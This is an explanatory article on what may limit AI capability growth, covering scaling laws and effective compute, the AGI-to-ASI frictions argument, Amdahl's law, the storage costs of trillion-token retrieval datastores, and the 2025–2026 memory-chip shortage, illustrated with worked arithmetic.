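# Limits to AI growth from storage, algorithmic complexity, energy and the joining of subsystems

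## Four ways to make an AI system more capable, and what it means for one to hit a limit

Limits to AI growth are constraints that slow, or might one day stop, gains in what AI systems can do. Developers can make a system more capable in four broad ways, called amplification pathways. They can give it more stored knowledge, better algorithms, more hardware and the power to run it, or more subsystems that work as one. Each uses resources such as memory chips, electricity or researchers' time, and a shortage of any one can hold back the rest.

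Most of these systems are language models, programs that read and write text. They process text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Training sets these numbers. The program predicts the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the real token, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

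An AI system can store knowledge in its parameters or in a datastore, a searchable text collection outside the model from which it fetches passages when someone asks a question. The cost of storage and memory limits this approach. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, but computational difficulty limits them, since for some problems every known method needs a number of steps that grows very quickly with the size of the problem. More hardware needs more electricity, so this approach depends on the energy supply and on how much computation a chip does per unit of energy. Joining subsystems, such as thousands of chips in one training run or several models that divide up a task, causes losses of its own because parts sit idle while others finish, messages take time, and an error in one part spreads to the next.

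### Hard limits, bottlenecks and diminishing returns

People use the word "limit" for three different situations. A hard limit is a bound set by mathematics or physics that no amount of spending can change. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists several. No signal travels faster than light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). These bounds are absolute, but they may be so far off that nobody reaches them. The report also notes that many results on computational difficulty concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires. According to the report, the list does not settle whether any particular feat, such as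 simulating a whole human brain, is possible.

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage, price or delay currently limits how fast AI improves. More money, time or invention can ease it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has separate terms for a bottleneck and a ceiling. The bottleneck is an adjustment cost: supply chains strain when firms buy chips quickly, and the cost rises more than proportionally with the rate of investment. Buying more slowly reduces it. The ceiling is a limit on usable computation, set by the heat that chips give off. Beyond that limit, extra hardware adds little, however much anyone spends.

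With diminishing returns nothing has run out at all. Each further unit simply buys less than the one before. The standard example in AI is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. In its simplest form the formula reads

error = floor + a × C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute, a is a constant, and the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The reducible error is whatever lies above the floor. The exponent 0.05 serves here as an illustration. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and so removes about 11% of it. A hundred times the compute removes about 21%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million.

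The curve has no point at which improvement stops. In practice, each tenfold step takes more money and electricity than the last, until one of them runs short. The formula also doesn't measure how useful an 11% cut in error is. Error in predicting text is not the same as ability to do a job, and a small drop in error could take a model from failing a task to passing it. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether useful abilities grow in proportion to compute or each equal step in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. They add that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges, but that researchers have found cases where simple ones fail.

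### How growth factors multiply

Developers do not have to achieve each tenfold step by buying more chips alone, because chips also improve and software needs fewer operations for the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware delivers 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. These gains multiply to 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the researchers round down to 10.

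That product is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. A data centre whose software needs a third as many operations does the work of one three times its size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calls this effect "software efficiency", meaning that less training compute is needed for the same capability. Under the illustrative scaling law above, tenfold growth in effective compute every year would cut reducible error by 11% a year and halve it in six years.

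The three factors do not deserve equal trust.

- **Hardware, 1.5.** This rate has held for about six decades, and the report treats it as the least uncertain.
- **Investment, 2.5.** This one has held for about a decade. Ten more years of it would multiply annual spending by about 9,500, which is hard to picture for budgets that are already large.
- **Algorithms, 3.** The figure comes partly from image recognition, where researchers measured how much less compute it takes to match AlexNet, a well-known program of 2012. Work on language models points to similar or higher rates over shorter periods, and one estimate that the report cites is 6.

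Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the yearly product to 22.5, so after ten years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about a thousand. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the compute cost of running a fixed piece of AI work would still fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. A stall in one factor would therefore slow growth a great deal without ending it. Multiplying the factors assumes that they move independently, which is doubtful because people find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need hardware.

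### How fast measured capability is growing

AI systems are still becoming more capable. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The rate for models without that feature was 6 points a year. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a year's progress now equals about 70% of the gap between those two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4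 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which press reports say adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a work week and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

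For much the same models, one of these measures rises in a straight line and the other doubles, so the shape of the curve depends on the scale. The choice of tasks also matters, because METR's long horizons come largely from work with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work inside AI companies shows far shorter horizons than the benchmarks do, and the company figures give him some support. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents (models that act in steps and use tools) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those numbers imply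 a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far short of a week. But the 46% was up from 23% in March, seven months earlier, and although the level is in dispute, the rise is not.

### The argument of *From AGI to ASI*

Whether such growth could carry on past human ability is the subject of *From AGI to ASI*. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, Genewein and colleagues mean a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. By ASI, artificial superintelligence, they mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. They see four routes from one to the other, which could run in parallel:

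- scaling up compute, models and data;
- a shift to a new algorithmic paradigm, such as a completely different architecture;
- groups of AGI agents that achieve together what no single one could;
- recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

The list divides the field differently from the four amplification pathways. Scaling covers hardware and much of stored knowledge, a paradigm shift falls under algorithms, and groups of agents are one way of joining subsystems. Recursive improvement has no counterpart in the list because it is a loop that could speed up all the others.

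The paper lists seven frictions that could slow progress along these routes, and for each it gives something that might counter it. Among them, high-quality text for training may run out later this decade. Models can generate more, but naively training a model on its own output makes it worse, so someone has to select which text to use. Demand for money, chips and energy may outgrow supply, unless AI earns enough to pay for the expansion. Current kinds of neural network may prove insufficient. Models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. Nobody yet has a quick, general test of ability above the human level, and without one a self-improving system has no reliable signal to improve against. Governments or companies may deliberately slow development.

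The remaining obstacle is that research gets harder as a field matures. The report cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The reply is that artificial researchers would be easy to multiply. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, there would be enough to run 18 times as many of them after a little over a year.

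The authors attach no probabilities to any of this. They conclude only that continued acceleration cannot be ruled out. No friction on the list is known to be fatal, but one could still be. The reply about artificial researchers covers only the thinking part of research, and the authors acknowledge that experiments still have to be run.

### Amdahl's law and the slowest input

How much that matters is a question with an old answer. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job left at its old speed caps the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose engineers make a share p of a job s times faster and leave the remainder alone. A job that took one hour now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so the overall gain is

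1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is 90%, a tenfold speed-up of that share makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, and a hundredfold speed-up makes it 9.2 times faster. Even if the 90% took no time, the whole job would be only ten times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as before. After the hundredfold speed-up, that 10% accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total time. Speeding up the fast part further then helps little, while halving the time the slow part takes nearly doubles the speed of the whole job.

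This is why the slowest input sets the pace, and why which input is slowest changes over time. As other inputs improve, the one that hasn't accounts for a larger share of the delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a small model of this change. It compares the computing capacity available when software progress alone would yield AGI with the capacity AGI needs, and it supposes that ASI needs 100 times more. With eight times the capacity needed for AGI, infrastructure stays ahead throughout. With twice the capacity, infrastructure becomes the constraint somewhere between AGI and ASI. With three-quarters of it, both arrive late. The numbers are scenario assumptions, not estimates, but in the model the amount of available hardware alone determines whether the same software meets an early bottleneck, a late one or none.

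METR spent 11 weeks examining internal research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and reported its findings in November 2026 (summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Amdahl's law would explain a gap of that size if AI made about 52% of the work that sets the pace 12 times faster and the rest ran as before. Inflated self-reports would also explain it, and these ratings came from informal polls and interviews. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind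 that figure.

In Amdahl's formula, the division of the job is also fixed, but in research it can change. If AI systems take over more kinds of work, p rises, and at 99% the ceiling is a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Better hypotheses might also reduce the number of experiments needed, which would shrink the slow part directly. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic. That is consistent with a company still well below its ceiling, but it doesn't show which input would become the limit first if the pace kept rising.

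## Storing a trillion-token text collection for retrieval

Stored knowledge is the easiest pathway to extend, because a developer can add documents to a datastore without a new training run. The largest openly released datastore in 2024 was MassiveDS, with 1.4 trillion tokens. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built it to test whether a model's answers keep improving as its datastore grows, as they do with more parameters or training text. The models they used are now several generations old, but the files and settings are public, so anyone can work out what such a store costs.

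### How a model retrieves a passage

MassiveDS works in five steps.

1. A program cuts the text into passages of at most 256 words.
2. A small neural network, the retriever, turns each passage into a vector. This is a list of 768 numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. The retriever, Contriever, has 177 million parameters.
3. The program saves all the vectors in an index. MassiveDS uses a flat index, which is a plain uncompressed list.
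4. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too. The program multiplies this vector with each stored one, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a close match.
5. The three best passages go into the context ahead of the question, with the best one nearest to it, and the language model writes its answer.

The language model does not change. Preparing the store also takes little compute compared with training. The retriever processes each token once, at about two FLOP per parameter, so all of MassiveDS takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 120 times as much.

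### What the 2024 experiments found

About 83% of MassiveDS comes from general web crawls. The rest is scientific papers, code, encyclopedia articles, books, forum answers, mathematics and biomedical text. Shao and colleagues wanted to test stores ranging from 1% to 100% of the full size, but building a separate index for each would have taken too much computation. Instead, they searched the full store once, kept the best 1,000 passages per question, and discarded some at random to imitate a smaller store.

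The tested models have 1 to 13 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Pythia and OLMo families. The table gives percentage scores for Llama 2 7B with no datastore, with the better of two Wikipedia datastores, and with all of MassiveDS.

| Test | No datastore | Wikipedia only | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.9 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search-engine queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
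| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |

Retrieval helped most on tasks that required recalling a fact. With 100 billion tokens to search, Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model matched the 12-billion-parameter one on the two factual tests. On MMLU and MedQA the gains were small, and the Pythia models stayed close to random guessing regardless of what the store contained, since a model has to be able to reason about a passage to make use of it.

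The middle column shows that either Wikipedia collection alone gives most of the improvement, although the two together make up only about 2% of MassiveDS. On Natural Questions, either one gives all of the improvement, but that test favours Wikipedia because its annotators took the answers from there.

Shao and colleagues saw no obvious saturation in the gains from a larger datastore, but they plotted datastore size on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a graph means that growing from 140 billion tokens to 1.4 trillion brings the same gain as growing from 14 billion to 140 billion, but requires ten times as much additional disk space.

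### Later datastores

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 show this flattening more clearly. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) split 264 million web documents into 12 equal parts and added them one at a time. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the score on Natural Questions (measured here by word overlap with the right answer) rose from 40.3 with one part to 44.2 with two and 46.3 with four. The remaining eight parts added only 1.6 points. A bigger store helped because it was more likely to contain the answer; the models got no better at using the text they were given. Still, with two parts to search, the 4-billion-parameter model outscored an 8-billion-parameter model with one.

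Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, fitted a formula to the same kind of curve. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch and gave them stores of up to 20 billion tokens. In their fit, retrieval lowers the error by

k × log(1 + ηR)

where R is the size of the store, η is a large constant, and k depends on the model's size and how much text it trained on. A logarithm never stops rising, but it soon rises very slowly. In the median case, 91% of the largest gain had arrived once the store held one token per parameter. If that ratio carried over to a model with a trillion parameters, a store about the size of MassiveDS would be enough. That is an extrapolation of more than 300-fold from the largest model they trained, so it is a guess. Nor is it clear that larger models need retrieval less. In these experiments small models gained more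 in the probability they gave to the right answer, while large ones gained more in the share of multiple-choice questions they got right.

Adding text to a collection can also make search results worse. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), a study of agents that search by matching words, enlarged a collection from 100,000 documents to a million by adding long educational web pages. Every method got worse because the added pages contained so many accidental matches. The weakest method fell from 77% to 69%, and the best from 84% to 79%.

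Cleaning the store may therefore help more than enlarging it. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) cut their web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion and added books, papers and teaching material. The resulting collection, CompactDS, has 380 billion words, about a third as many as MassiveDS. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, it beat MassiveDS on three of MMLU's four subject groups. Retrieval from CompactDS also raised that model's score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 39.8 to 53.1. It raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score on the same test from 57.8 to 65.4, but the larger model did worse with retrieval in all three subjects of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

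A better retriever also helps. *ReasonIR* (2025) trained one for questions that need reasoning and ran it over a filtered MassiveDS. It added 3.9 points on MMLU and 7.1 on GPQA over the models' scores without retrieval. An experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows how much room for improvement remains. They used the known answers to pick the three most useful of 100 passages that the search had found. With these passages, which ordinary search had failed to rank at the top, the 8-billion-parameter model's average gain rose from 14.5% to 32.6%. That put it slightly ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval.

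### What the storage costs

MassiveDS holds 1.44 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, the text takes 5.8 terabytes (TB). It contains about 1.08 trillion words, or 4.2 billion passages of 256 words. Each passage is stored as a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, or 3,072 bytes, so the vectors take 13 TB, more than twice as much as the text. Lyu and colleagues give 12.4 TB for the actual index. Shorter passages would make the index bigger. With passages of 256 tokens instead of 256 words, it would take 17 TB.

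The published files contain some duplication. In *MassiveDS-140B*, the uploader rulins describes four layers in the smaller release: raw text, passages, vectors and an index built from the vectors. The same layers for the full store would take up about 38 TB. Because that size was awkward for the hosting site, Hugging Face, *MassiveDS 1.4T* offers the passages and vectors for download but leaves users to rebuild the index.

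If disks cost $25 per terabyte to buy and cloud storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, the last column gives both the price of the disks and the monthly cloud bill. The $25 figures are round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, not quoted prices from 2026.

| Collection | Data | Vectors | Cost at $25 per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveDS, 1.44 trillion tokens | 5.8 TB | 13 TB | $470 |
| Training corpus, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 135 TB | $4,900 |
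| All usable public text, 400 trillion tokens | 1,600 TB | 3,600 TB | $130,000 |
| Web archive, 10 billion raw pages of 100 kilobytes | 1,000 TB | none | $25,000 |
| Video, one million hours at 5 megabits per second | 2,250 TB | none | $56,000 |

The page size and video quality are also assumptions, and a real operator would keep spare copies, but none of this changes the conclusion much. Even if the price were ten times higher and the operator kept three copies, storing all usable public text with its vectors would cost about $4 million, which a large AI developer could easily afford.

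A datastore is expensive because it must be searched quickly. With a flat index, the computer must search all 13 TB for every question. Lyu and colleagues note that MassiveDS needs over 12 TB of working memory to avoid waits of several minutes, and working memory costs far more per terabyte than disk. Their own store avoids most of this memory use by searching in two steps. For the first, they divide each vector into 256 pieces and store a short code for each piece instead of its exact numbers. This shrinks the index to 456 gigabytes (GB), which fits in the memory of one large server. The first search finds up to 1,000 candidates, and the second compares those exactly, using full vectors read from disk. A cruder code with 64 pieces needs only 125 GB but lowers average accuracy by one point. At 256 bytes per vector, an index for MassiveDS would take about 1.1 TB of memory.

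Finding the passages takes very little compute. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching one part of their collection takes about 7 million FLOP, while their smallest model needs 1.7 trillion to read the passages and write an answer. The model has to repeat that reading for every question, and Shao and colleagues left it out when they showed that retrieval gives better results for the same training compute. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) makes the same objection, that a claim of lower total cost must also include indexing, searching, storage and the extra text in the context. A larger model without retrieval might be cheaper for a busy service, and the 2024 results can't rule this out.

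### Knowledge stored in the parameters

The alternative is to have the model memorise the text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can hold by training models on artificial facts, each with a subject, an attribute and a value. Because the facts were artificial, the researchers knew exactly how much information they contained. A birthplace picked at random from 256 towns, for example, is 8 bits, since eight yes-or-no answers identify it. The researchers counted the facts that a trained model could reproduce to work out how many bits it had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up only 8 bits of memory.

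Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-type models, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). They separated what a model memorises about particular data from the general patterns it learns, and found that models memorise until they are full and only then begin to generalise. The two figures measure different things, so the estimate can't be much more precise than 2 to 4 bits.

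At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 250 to 500 GB. That is too little to store MassiveDS word for word, which would take 1.4 TB even if compressed to a quarter of its size. But text is repetitive, and a model can store the facts without storing every sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters can hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also includes a much higher estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024), that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Part of the difference is probably due to how often the model is trained on each fact, because Lu and colleagues found that capacity also depends on the number of passes.

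In practice, models learn much less than their training text contains. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models on a collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens and then let them search the same collection. On MMLU, search helped as much as multiplying the training compute by 4.9 on average, which means training had not extracted everything useful. The multiplier fell to 2.9 for the largest model, so better-trained models do seem to extract more. The gap is largest for rare facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of the questions correctly from memory and 74% with search and a second program to sort the results.

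Knowledge in parameters also needs more expensive storage. To answer quickly, a model needs its parameters in fast memory next to the processor, whereas most of a datastore can stay on disk. Rare facts are therefore cheaper to store in the datastore.

### Storage cost against the supply of text

The table above makes it implausible that the cost of storing text on disk caps what AI systems can know. The rival claim is that good text will run out first. The best-known estimate, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022, since revised), puts the usable stock of public human text at about 400 trillion tokens. Based on projected growth in training sets, the paper's median year for using up that stock is 2028. A training run on all of it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

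The training set for Llama 3, which Meta reported in 2024 as roughly 15 trillion tokens, is about 4% of that estimated stock. If training sets doubled every year, they would equal the whole stock in just under five years, close to the projected date. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) repeats a warning that this could happen as early as 2026 if developers overtrain, meaning that they use more text than a model of a given size needs. Epoch AI's index showed no sign of this by late 2026 and was still climbing at its faster rate. But text could be getting scarce without slowing the index's rise, because the faster rate began with reasoning models, whose gains come partly from methods that don't need more human text.

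One such method is synthetic data, text that models write for other models to train on. The supply is unlimited, but the quality isn't assured. Genewein and colleagues noted the need for selection, and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* points out that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language. Selection is easiest where a program can do it, for instance by running generated code to check that it works. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires problems with checkable answers rather than more prose, so it suits mathematics and programming.

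Both methods are much better at teaching a model skills than facts. A model can practise algebra indefinitely, but it can't learn the population of a town it has never read about that way. The results of Fang and colleagues suggest a third approach that does help with facts, which is to get more out of existing text. If searching old training data improves a model as much as using several times the compute would, the stock of text will last longer than its token count implies.

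Villalobos and colleagues also consider private text and learning from other kinds of data that are more plentiful. Video is an obvious candidate, but the cost of disks would start to matter again. At the quality assumed in the table, one hour of video takes as much space as 560 million tokens of text, and disks for a billion hours would cost about $56 million.

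## The memory-chip shortage of 2025 and 2026

A model's parameters and a quickly searchable index both need memory faster than disk, and this memory became scarce during 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it cost about $15 per gigabyte on average, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. At that price, the chips to hold MassiveDS's 12.4 TB index would cost about $190,000, compared with about $300 for disks.

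### The levels of memory

Computers combine several kinds of memory because the fastest kinds are small and expensive. On-chip memory is part of the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM chips right beside the processor. Ordinary DRAM, the working memory of servers, laptops and phones, comes from the same factories as HBM. Flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its contents when the power is off.

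| Level | Typical size | Speed | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | 0.1–0.2 GB | tens of TB per second | part of the processor |
| HBM | 288 GB per AI processor | 19.2 TB per second | heading toward $32 |
| Ordinary DRAM | 1,500 GB per central processor | about 1 TB per second | about $15 |
| Flash | several thousand GB per drive | about 0.01 TB per second | about $2 |

The HBM size and speed are for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 AI processor, and come from TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The DRAM size is for the central processors in the same system and comes from IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). The DRAM price is an average that includes HBM. The flash price is for an older benchmark chip, and newer chips cost less. The on-chip figures and the DRAM and flash speeds are round numbers.

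### Why a processor waits for data

A language model handles a request in two phases, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calls prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. Each parameter that the processor loads serves many tokens, so the speed depends on how fast the processor does arithmetic. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. The processor has to load the parameters again for each token.

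Consider a model with 70 billion parameters of four bits each, or 35 GB in total. Rubin needs 1.8 milliseconds to read them from HBM. The arithmetic for one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. At Rubin's advertised 50 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, that is about 3 microseconds of work. With a single user, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Engineers call this mismatch the memory wall. (Moving the data also takes far more energy than computing with it.)

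The mismatch puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

With 16-bit parameters, Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB. A memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second therefore limits it to at most 137 tokens per second, even on a processor with faster arithmetic. Four-bit parameters raise the limit to about 550.

Some techniques can raise it further. Several processors can each hold part of the model and read their parts at the same time. A small model can draft a few tokens for the large one to check together, so that one reading of the parameters yields more than one token. Models called mixtures of experts save bandwidth by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8×7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

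### The KV cache

Parameters are only part of what the processor reads. In the step called attention, a language model compares the newest token with every earlier one in its context, the text it can take into account. For each token it computes keys, which are lists of numbers used in the comparison, and values, which hold the information to pass on when the comparison finds a match. The model keeps these lists so that it needn't recompute them for every new token. The stored lists are the KV cache, and their size in bytes is

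2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. A model has many layers, and each layer has several heads that make comparisons in parallel. The head size is the number of entries in each key or value.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With two bytes per number, its key-value cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. Patel and Singh give a cache size of 42.9 GB for a context of 131,000 tokens. The processor has to read the cache along with the parameters, which lowers the ceiling from 137 tokens per second to 105. For a model of the same shape with a million tokens of context, the cache alone would take about 328 GB, more than the 288 GB of memory on one Rubin.

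The cache also limits how many people can share a processor. An operator can serve many users at once and read the parameters once for all of them, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. But each user needs a separate cache. If the four-bit model takes 35 GB of Rubin's memory and each user has 10,000 tokens of context, there is room for 77 users. Each step then reads about 287 GB, and the processor generates at most 5,100 tokens per second in total, about nine times as many as for one user. Operators want so much memory because serving more users per processor lowers the cost of each token.

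### How the shortage developed

The shortage followed a glut. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory in early 2023. Conditions returned to normal in 2024, and prices for immediate delivery began to rise sharply in May 2025. That October SK Hynix, one of the three large makers, said it had sold all of its output for 2026. A month later the computer makers Dell and HP warned of shortages, according to The Straits Times' *Tech firms from Dell to HP warn of memory chip squeeze*.

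The other two large makers are Samsung and Micron. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. The Chinese maker CXMT had about 9%. A year earlier, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron held the whole HBM market, with SK Hynix at 57%, as LaPedus reports in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*.

Demand for HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory. In *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, Sharma (2026) quotes Micron's business chief as saying that making one bit of HBM means giving up about three bits of ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* puts the figure at about four bits. HBM chips need extra area for their vertical connections, and stacking wastes some chips because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of working,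 78% of 12-layer stacks would work. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that a Samsung executive expects HBM to make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. If he means shares of factory capacity, and total capacity stays the same, the capacity left for ordinary memory will shrink by about an eighth.

The research firm TrendForce tracks revenue and contract prices by quarter.

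| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change in contract price of ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $41.4 billion | up |
| Fourth, 2025 | $53.6 billion | +45–50% |
| First, 2026 | $97.0 billion | +93–98% |
| Second, 2026 | $154.7 billion | +58–63% (forecast) |
| Third, 2026 | $192.6 billion | up |

If the forecast for the second quarter was right, contract prices rose about 4.6-fold in three quarters. Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reports that shipments were still rising along with prices at the start of this period. Cloud companies then began ordering general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, which Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) attributes to the growing use of trained models. By the following quarter suppliers had very little stock left, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). They gave most of their new capacity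 to servers, and Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports only modest growth in shipments. Prices are now rising more slowly. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* forecasts an increase of 10–15% for the last quarter of 2026, partly because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases.

Counterpoint's revenue and shipment figures for the third quarter of 2026 are often quoted together, but they cover different periods. Revenue rose 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose about 4% from the previous quarter, according to IT之家. The revenue figure looks sound, because TrendForce's numbers give a yearly rise of 365%. Yearly growth in shipments was probably well above 4%. SK Hynix expects the industry's DRAM volume to grow by about 25% in 2027 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). If volume grew that fast in the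 year to the third quarter of 2026 too, the average price rose to about 3.75 times its earlier level. Higher prices would then account for most of the extra revenue, rather than nearly all of it, as they would if shipments had grown only 4% over the year.

Ordinary DRAM prices rose faster than HBM prices, partly because AI agents do more of their work on general-purpose processors. Counterpoint finds that data centres now have one such processor for every two AI processors, up from one for every four. HBM's average price was lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, because the older generation became cheaper and the new one, HBM4, came late. HBM prices are now catching up, and *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast of a 121% rise in 2027.

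Flash has become more expensive as well. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments were 14% higher than a year earlier and revenue was nearly 400% higher, according to Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno*, so the price per bit had more than quadrupled. The outlook is less clear than for DRAM. Counterpoint expects tight supply through 2027 because most new capacity will arrive in 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*. But TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* lists a July report whose title mentions flash oversupply in 2027, and the benchmark flash price stopped rising in October after 21 months of increases.

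### New factories and the forecasts for 2030

A memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Micron expects new plants in Idaho and New York to start production from 2027 onwards. SK Hynix is preparing the first factory at its Yongin site in South Korea. Counterpoint expects most large new plants to start in 2028. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that Counterpoint also expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, which is about 22% a year.

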